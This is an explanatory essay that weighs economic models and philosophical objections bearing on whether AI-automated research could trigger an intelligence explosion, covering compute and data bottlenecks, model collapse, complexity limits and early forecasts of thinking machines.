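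The economists compared this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's research staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as the threshold requires. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop may have been even weaker.

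Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, draws on the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while by the economists' figures it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Naam still expects AI to keep improving far faster than nearly any other technology.

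The whole difference could come from how much AI is assumed to have raised research effort. If the other numbers stay the same, Naam's range corresponds to an increase by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, not 4. That is quite plausible, even if Anthropic's staff were right about their own productivity, because labor is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If labor has a weight of one third, four times as much labor produces only about 1.6 times as much research. The loop would then need to be about five times stronger, which is the low end of Naam's range.

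However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent a point, but each of the last four would have added about 19 percent, which is more than the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note that METR published that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", because the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

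A weak feedback loop today also doesn't imply a weak one after full automation. Chan and colleagues point out that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. Any further gain in efficiency would then translate directly into more researchers, as in step 3 of the derivation. Naam asked whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but his figure of 5 to 10 measures a loop that still includes people.

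Some of Naam's other arguments do apply to a fully automated laboratory. According to Smith, Naam argued in a later post that large swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. That would make λ low, and r falls in proportion to λ. If β were 0.5, r would be 2 with λ at 1 but only 0.8 with λ at 0.4. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating, a view that is harder to maintain since METR's November assessment of Anthropic. He acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be the next to do so.

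### Computing power as a second input

Jones's model contains only labor, but AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. To include it, economists replace labor with a combined measure of research effort, F:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is the computing power available for experiments, and γ is its weight compared with labor. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by thinking harder and running fewer, better experiments, but if it is low, extra researchers mostly wait for computers to become free.

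Suppose labor and computing power have equal weights and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to:

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Start with K and L both at 1, which makes F equal to 1. Ten times the labor raises F to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. With unlimited labor the second term disappears and F reaches 1 / 0.5, or 2. Even an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the laboratory's output. Other values of σ give very different results:

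| Labor multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

The columns give similar results when labor merely doubles, and differ widely only when labor has grown far beyond computing power. A thousandfold increase in labor, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues have in mind, would multiply research effort by anywhere from 2 to 266, depending on the column. No AI company's labor has yet outgrown its computing power that much, so the modest gains measured so far are little evidence of whether computing power would stop an explosion.

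The σ = 0.8 column also shows that the speed-up can be large even with a bottleneck. The bottleneck rules out endless acceleration, but an eightfold increase in effort would initially fit a year of research into about six weeks.

### Two incompatible estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion depends on σ when the stock of computers is fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition, r > 1, applies. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share must exceed 1, so r must exceed 2 if labor and computing have equal shares. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

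Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace people with computers, the more it should respond by buying additional computing power per employee. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58. On that estimate, labor and computing power are good substitutes, and limited computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

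But as the best models grow, researchers may need more computing power for each experiment to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input was the number of experiments near the size of the best models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, because models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

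The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and the data aren't good enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first estimate. But they argue that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so reversed it.

Their only source on research computing power was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second estimate so assumes that the number of experiments near full size never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both of the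 paper's estimates could be wrong.

### Davidson's reply on computing power

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, has an answer to the bottleneck objection that applies even if σ is below 1. Many experiments consist of training and running AI models, so better software should reduce the computing power they need. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, whereas the objection depends on the assumption that only the number of researchers grows.

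In the formula for F, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever σ is. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, raising K and L from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If both inputs grow in proportion to A, research effort does too, as in the model without computing power, and the condition is again r > 1.

The reply assumes that experiments and AI labor become more efficient at similar rates. They might not, because experiments consist mostly of training models and AI labor consists of running them, and a technique that speeds up one doesn't necessarily speed up the other. If the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other, the one that improves more slowly limits the overall rate of progress.

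Davidson's argument also fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models. Better software lets a company run more experiments on the same hardware, but the company also uses it to train more powerful models, and then has to test new ideas on models that powerful. Whitfill and Wu observe that the two effects cancel out. If efficiency doubles, the company could run twice as many experiments of the old size, but each new experiment has to be twice as big.

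A company might avoid this bottleneck by keeping its models at one size for a while and improving the software at that size. It could also learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If researchers can do this reliably from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better at extrapolating than people are. An AI that kept getting better at it would ease the bottleneck. Extrapolating well depends partly on research judgment, because someone has to work out which small results will hold up in a large model.

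The efficiency of small models improved by an estimated 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the largest. Many of the best ideas of recent years evidently helped mainly at large scale, so researchers who ran only small experiments would have missed much of their value. If future ideas are similar, better algorithms will stop producing gains unless training runs also keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues mention a more hopeful explanation, that researchers found ideas suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might look for different kinds of ideas.

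The stock of computers also grows. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already operating, at least within individual companies, and that it could help sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak. But the economic loop is slower because it requires building data centers and supplying them with electricity. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research could go no faster than that, AI would still improve quickly, but it would not make years of progress in months.

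### Scarce data

AI also needs data to learn from. In the Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters. Much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

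Reed thinks that collecting this data would take months or years, however clever the AI was. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings. Their first attempt at training on the recordings would probably fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed expects delays like these to stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

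Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes training environments for AI companies, and he already sees a shortage of experts. To teach models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. He says companies that hurry will "just produce slop". This qualifies the story of the AI company employee who used AI to generate about a thousand environments, because the number of environments doesn't show how much a model can learn from them.

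Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than AI does, so a better way of learning must exist. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a more efficient learning method fairly soon and thinks it would transfer between fields. He also expects money to help, now that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

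The teenager is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI will discover it quickly. Human researchers have known about this gap for decades without closing it. Reed adds that even an efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist, and he expects automated researchers to be worst at finding fundamentally new methods. But AI research may need less outside data than most fields, because the experts already work at the companies and a computer can check much of the code. The data objection is probably stronger against AI that quickly masters every profession than against AI that speeds up its own development.

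Cunningham and colleagues discuss a related argument, that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data. They suspect that a company can gain only once from filtering the text used for pretraining. Training environments seem to have more room for improvement, and AI could help design them. If so, an automated laboratory would produce better data as part of its work, and r already includes the difficulty of producing it. Data becomes a separate bottleneck only where the laboratory has to wait for people or for events in the outside world.

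### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in March that friction grows with scale, an argument that doesn't depend on any one bottleneck. The economists' model helps show how much friction would stop the feedback, because the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose better software leads to better models, better models to more research, more research to more ideas, and more ideas to better software. If each of these four links loses 20 percent, the loop keeps only 41 percent of its strength. A loop with an initial strength of 2 drops to 0.8 and dies out, but one with an initial strength of 3 drops to 1.2 and keeps accelerating. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, but whether they are large enough to stop the feedback depends on how strong the loop was to begin with.

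One of his reasons was that a researcher can usefully direct only three or four AI agents. By September, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) described companies running thousands of agents at once and getting fairly productive work from them. Both can be true, since a company with a thousand researchers directing three or four agents each would have thousands of agents. His limit would be wrong if the number of useful agents per researcher kept rising, or if agents could direct one another without people.

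Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of processors together. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He expects good ideas to become the scarce resource once software is easy to write.

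Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes in training, it can at most halve the total cost, and the gains then stop until something improves the other process. A process may also have a natural limit. If a program uses 50 percent of a processor's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

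A spurt could look exactly like the start of an explosion. Each new model would help produce the next one faster, and the company's measurements might show the loop well above the threshold. Lambert's forecast would differ from an explosion only later, when the easily improved parts could be improved no further. Part of the dispute is therefore whether AI will learn to improve the remaining parts before then.

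### The missing measurements

AI companies have, or could collect, most of the numbers that would narrow this dispute. Outsiders need to know how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown since 2024, because the older figures give an r of about 1 and small corrections in either direction would change the conclusion. They also need to know how much more research each new model makes possible. Asking staff how much faster they work than they would without AI gives an average over many models. To measure the gain from the newest model, a company could randomly assign some teams that model and others the previous one, then compare what they achieve.

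To measure how well labor can replace computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, but AI agents could supply some of the labor. Managers could also estimate how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their estimates would be less reliable than experimental results. The table of elasticities also suggests that doubling labor is too small a change to tell us much. An experiment with a hundred times the usual number of AI agents on the same computers would tell us much more.

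Companies have a commercial reason to keep such results private. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the justification for Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment was that the missing evidence might help competitors develop similar techniques. No public data exist on how much the companies spend running AI for their own research, a figure Cunningham and colleagues need to calculate the growth of research effort.

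The size of experiment needed may matter most, because it determines which other numbers are important. If small experiments are good enough, Davidson's reply works, the elasticity of substitution hardly matters, and an automated laboratory accelerates whenever r is above 1. If only experiments near full size are informative, even an r of 2 might not produce acceleration without many more chips. AI companies already have years of relevant records and could publish how often their small experiments led to the right conclusion, and whether that rate has changed as models have grown.

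## Objections to the very idea of an intelligence explosion

Some critics object to the idea of an intelligence explosion itself, and would do so even if AI companies published all the data economists want. Some say that intelligence is not the kind of thing that can explode, others that nobody has given good reasons to expect such growth, and others that it is mathematically impossible.

### Is there a single quantity to increase?

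Good's argument ranks machines and people on one scale of intelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complains that Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on superintelligence, also seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, though neither discusses it at any length in his books. The objection runs:

1. Intelligence is a collection of different abilities with no common scale.
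2. An explosion is runaway growth in some quantity.
3. So intelligence can't explode.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives reasons to accept the first premise for machines. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unconscious movements by people who knew the answer. A model might also get the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to other tasks, so Mitchell suggests testing AI with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

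Her argument is a good reason to distrust any graph with "intelligence" on the vertical axis. But an ability can grow even if nobody can measure it well.

Chalmers restated the case for an explosion without using the concept of intelligence. His version needs two abilities, G and H. A system with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with G. H can be any ability people care about, such as doing science, but it must rise when G rises far enough. Suppose G is programming ability, and people build a machine with 1.1 times their own. That machine can build one with at least 1.21 times the human level, and after 49 such generations, machines have more than 100 times the human level.

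This answers the objection, because the argument no longer needs a common scale. It also shows how unevenly abilities could grow in an explosion. Chalmers thinks an explosion in G is more likely to bring an explosion in scientific ability than in happiness. A weaker link between the abilities may be enough, though, since a machine that is excellent at design but very bad at chemistry might still design another machine that is good at chemistry.

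The reply does not show that any ability amplifies itself in this way. Chalmers also admits that the result depends on the measure, because growth by a constant factor on one scale is growth by a constant amount on a logarithmic one. The economists' models partly avoid this problem by measuring software efficiency, whose natural unit is the computing power needed to reach a given result. So the lack of a single scale neither rules out an explosion nor limits its speed, but it does mean that one ability could explode while others improve far less.

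### Chollet's argument from surroundings

In November 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published an essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His website now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which is a considerably weaker claim. Chollet blames the idea on a misunderstanding of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. Put together from the essay and a later interview, his argument is roughly this:

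1. Intelligence is always fitted to a situation. A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.
2. Most human ability is stored in civilization, not in individual brains, and no single brain has ever designed an intelligence.
3. When one part of such a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.
4. So a machine that improved its own "brain" would make steady progress, not explosive progress.

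Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet supported it with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this, because the theorem is about random problems, on which nothing beats brute-force search, while real problems come from a world with regularities that a system can learn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long promoted the idea of an intelligence explosion, also responded to the point about the theorem. Its *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that people can design nuclear reactors even though human brains evolved long before anyone needed to.

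The second premise is a much stronger objection to a lone machine redesigning itself than to the 2026 version of the idea, in which thousands of AI agents, trained on much of what civilization has written down, work inside a company with its computers and staff.

The remaining objection is that bottlenecks will prevent an explosion. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real and that "you can absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", but he expects no explosion because "no system exists in isolation". According to Mind Matters (2018), he thinks intelligence will keep rising at a linear pace, as he believes science has. But bottlenecks don't imply a linear pace. The economists' models show that the result depends on how easily one input can replace another and on whether the improved system can also work on the next bottleneck. Science is an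 imperfect comparison because, until recently, its discoveries could not do the work of additional scientists.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned a similar objection into a formula. In this model, intelligence only helps a researcher choose which idea to test, and every test takes the same time whoever chose it. If a fraction r of the available ideas are productive, and a researcher spots the best one with probability β and otherwise picks at random, then:

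Chance of picking a productive idea = β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten is productive, a researcher with β at 0.1 picks a productive one 19 percent of the time, so a perfect chooser, who always picks a productive one, is only 5.3 times as fast. The advantage approaches 10 times if productive ideas are extremely rare, but greater intelligence cannot raise it beyond that. In a simulation, the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units when each test took one.

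The ceiling of 10 comes from setting the weaker researcher's β at 0.1, and nobody knows the right value for people. The model also leaves out ways a cleverer researcher could save time on the tests themselves, such as designing one experiment to replace five. The argument still supports a limit on speed, which is strictest for work like drug trials. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker where the whole loop is digital, as it is in most AI research.

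An explosion in AI research might also change the outside world more slowly than it changes software. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, partly agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone does not give people influence. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, cites a calculation that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. This is a good argument against expecting a clever machine to cure cancer in a week, but a weaker one against expecting it to design a better training method, because the company has already built the data center.

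More recently, Chollet has described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. If he is right, talk of an IQ of 10,000 is meaningless. But today's models still need vastly more practice than a teenager to learn to drive, so by this measure they have much room to improve. Chalmers also argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit.

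Even if machines could not become any more intelligent, they could still become faster. Chalmers calls this possibility a speed explosion. Suppose machine researchers take two years to design hardware that runs them twice as fast. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and the total never passes four years. Physical limits and the time needed to build the chips would eventually end this. Chollet's objections therefore limit what an explosion could consist of and how fast it could go, but they don't rule one out. He accepts that AI can accelerate research.

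### Thorstad's demand for evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), grants nearly everything that Chollet disputes. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. His target is the predicted growth:

1. An intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating until machines are far beyond people, perhaps as far as people are beyond mice.
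2. Such growth would be extraordinary, so believing in it requires excellent evidence.
3. There are general reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical resources run short, and large increases in computing power have produced modest gains in performance.
4. The best-known defenses of the hypothesis don't provide the evidence.
5. So nobody should put much confidence in an intelligence explosion.

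Familiar kinds of growth are too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. As a warning about such curves, Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

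Thorstad's replies to defenses of the idea are also persuasive. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in design ability led Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

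In Bostrom's model, the rate at which AI improves is the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get infinite growth, he has to assume that the difficulty falls as machines improve. He based this on a hypothetical system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, which he thought roughly in line with the history of computing. But the effort was not constant, since the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

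Thorstad's point about computing power is less convincing. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other measures. But chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad also invites his opponents to name a measure related to intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete is now an obvious candidate, though it doesn't measure general intelligence.

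Several replies accept that Thorstad has refuted some arguments but deny that he has refuted the best ones. One commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, argued that the stronger case depends on the amount of research AI could do, not on its intelligence. If AI lowers the price of a year's worth of research fast enough, the amount of research could explode, and greater intelligence would follow, however one measures it. Machines could do a thousand times as much intellectual work as people even if they were not a thousand times smarter. This is the argument of the economists' models, in which progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

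cdkg and Davidson, in *rebooting the singularity*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is almost as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Their paper also treats twice as many AI researchers as twice as much research effort. A commenter objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. The reply was that copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter was not persuaded, and answered that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots and be "a literal groupthink factory". Both points are plausible, and a company could test them by comparing a thousand copies of one model with a mixture of models.

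Refuting the infinite growth in Bostrom's model also leaves open the possibility of growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord shows that this happens if an AI's rate of improvement is A × log(A), where A is its capability. Starting from 10, capability would reach about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

The replies are weaker on whether the growth would last. The reader who made the argument about the price of research thought further acceleration would hardly be extraordinary, since economic growth has accelerated over the very long run. But population growth also accelerated for centuries before it slowed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, takes runaway software progress seriously but calls the evidence on returns to research mixed.

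Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion has a low probability, not that it is physically impossible, and new evidence can change that probability. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is some evidence of acceleration, but not of acceleration that continues through many rounds. Thorstad's argument therefore remains strong against confident predictions of machines a thousand times more intelligent than people. It is much weaker against the prediction that AI will do ten years of AI research in one year, and it hardly applies to AI that speeds up research under human direction.

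### Improving the parts without closing the loop

The mathematician Klainerman (2026) makes a version of this objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. He acknowledges that AI already improves parts of the machinery that produces it. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he thinks improving parts under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself. Biologists have spent seventy years trying to make life from simple chemicals, and they have produced many of the components but not a set that keep one another going.

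The analogy is imperfect, because biologists are trying to start from nothing. An AI company, including its people, is already a working system that produces better models. Engineers can hand over one human task at a time and see whether the system still works, which biologists can't do with a cell that has never lived. But Klainerman's point applies to the last few tasks. If any of them is essential and AI can't do it, AI still can't improve itself without people.

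He thinks one such task is inventing new concepts. Training needs a measure of success, and he asks what the measure would have been for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics: "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" Nobody could have written down such a measure in advance. But evolution had no measure of success for physics either, and by selecting for survival and reproduction it produced brains that later discovered relativity. Chalmers similarly uses evolution to argue that a process without foresight can produce intelligence. That shows only that such a route exists, and evolution took billions of years.

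If Klainerman is right, AI will speed up work within existing frameworks while people make the fundamental changes in design. That would rule out an intelligence explosion that depends on such changes. Patel's argument that AI companies need few new concepts would then matter a great deal, because a long acceleration might be possible without fundamental changes.

### Models trained on their own output

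A self-improving AI would presumably learn from data that AI produced, and there are mathematical and experimental results suggesting that this makes models worse. Zhang and colleagues summarize two from 2024. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each generation of models learns from the output of earlier ones, the models gradually lose the variety of the original data. This is called model collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of such output can stop larger training sets from improving a model. From this, a critic can argue:

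1. A closed loop of self-improvement trains each model on the output of its predecessors.
2. Models trained that way degrade.
3. So the loop will run down instead of exploding.

For example, suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, the successor learns nothing about the disease, and neither will any later model if each is trained only on the previous model's output. Rare topics tend to disappear first.

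The example assumes that the successor is trained only on the earlier model's output, and that nobody checks or selects that output. An outside check changes the result. Suppose a model can prove a certain kind of theorem in one attempt out of twenty. If its successor learns from every attempt, 95 percent of its examples are wrong, but if a proof checker first removes the failures, all of them are right. The model wrote all the text, but the checker added information the model lacked, namely which attempts had worked. An experiment can do the same by showing which training method produced the better model. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program, could learn from games against itself because the rules determined who had won.

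Evidence from language models fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues report that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, repeated revision improved fluency, style and terminology much more than faithfulness to the original. Developers seem to have recognized the need for outside feedback, since almost all the new systems in the survey use an outside signal, such as running the code.

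An outside check protects only what it tests, so a model could keep finding correct proofs while losing unusual ways of finding them. The risk of degradation remains for work that nobody can check reliably. The results therefore rule out endless improvement by a system that learns only from its own unchecked text. They do not rule it out for a laboratory with experiments, customers and fresh data, though slow or unreliable checks can limit its speed. They hardly affect acceleration directed by people, because people also supply outside information.

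In the 1940s, John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves, while above that level the process "can become explosive". Zhang and colleagues suggest that for language models the threshold may be introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate and evaluate one's own operation. They find no evidence that current models fully have this ability. But it is unclear why a model would need introspection to design a successor. People built language models without understanding their own brains, and an AI agent in a laboratory can study a model's code and internal values as files, much as a human researcher does.

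### Problems that no machine can solve quickly

Logic sets limits that no increase in intelligence can remove. Klainerman notes that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether it is provable. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result, that no general procedure can determine whether a change to a program improves it.

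Both limits also apply to people, who have improved AI anyway. A company can make progress by finding some good changes and testing them, without a method that correctly judges every conceivable change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical "Gödel machine" rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, but practical systems test changes instead. The theorems rule out a machine that can answer every question, but not one that is much better than people at AI research.

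Computational complexity, the study of how much time problems require, suggests a more relevant argument:

1. Designing better AI involves searching an enormous number of possibilities.
2. For many search problems, the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
3. So each doubling of computing power lets an AI solve problems that are only slightly larger.
4. So self-improvement soon slows to a crawl.

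Until October 2026, the standard support for the second premise was the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a stronger version of the hypothesis is also false, and that many proofs that other problems are hard have lost their support.

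The new algorithms show that the time grows more slowly than any exponential of this kind, but it can still grow very fast. The middle column below uses 2^√n only as an example of such growth.

| Switches (n) | Steps if time is 2ⁿ | Steps if time is 2^√n | Steps if time is n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 10¹²⁰ | 1 million | 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10³⁰ | 100 million |

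In the first column, doubling the computing power always adds one switch, the kind of diminishing return the argument depends on. In the middle column, a doubling adds about 21 switches when n is 100 and about 201 when n is 10,000. The refutation therefore removes the best-known reason for expecting the harshest kind of slowdown. But a puzzle with 10,000 switches could still be too hard to solve in practice.

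No one knows whether 3-SAT has an algorithm as fast as those in the last column, where the time is some fixed power of n. This is the P versus NP question, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists have long believed that the answer is no. If they are right, some version of the hardness argument still holds.

Even that version would not rule out an explosion, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise. Hardness results of this kind concern exact solutions to the worst cases. AI researchers need methods that work well on the cases they have, and they have kept finding better neural networks without ever finding the best possible one. The results also describe how the time required grows with the size of the problem, and nobody has shown that each improvement in AI requires solving a larger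 instance of something like 3-SAT. If improvements did get harder in that way, the effect would appear in the measured returns to research.

The refutation doesn't show that an explosion is coming, either, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't make language models faster to train. But researchers had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years when an AI found the core of an algorithm that refuted it, which is a reason for caution about limits that nobody has proved.

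## Predictions of thinking machines from 1957 to 1990

Researchers have predicted thinking machines since the 1950s, often giving a date. Some of the boldest predictions came from people who had written the most advanced programs of their day, so ignorance of the field can't explain why those predictions failed.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics for work such as scheduling production. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his co-developer on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) distinguished well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known method of solution, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. They argued that computers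 could now start on ill-structured problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. Critics today draw a similar distinction between verifiable tasks and research judgment.

The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon and Newell had little evidence for their predictions. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer in Illinois composed music using rules of Renaissance counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few", but he made four predictions for the next ten years.

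| Prediction | At the deadline in November 1967 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Programs played at amateur level | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Not achieved | Achieved by 2026 at the latest |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Experimental pieces only | No agreed date |
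| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Only a minority were | Still only a minority |

Simon's chess prediction took 40 years to come true, instead of ten. He expected programs to play well by using human masters' rules of thumb, but Deep Blue, the program which fulfilled it, relied heavily on searching some 200 million positions a second.

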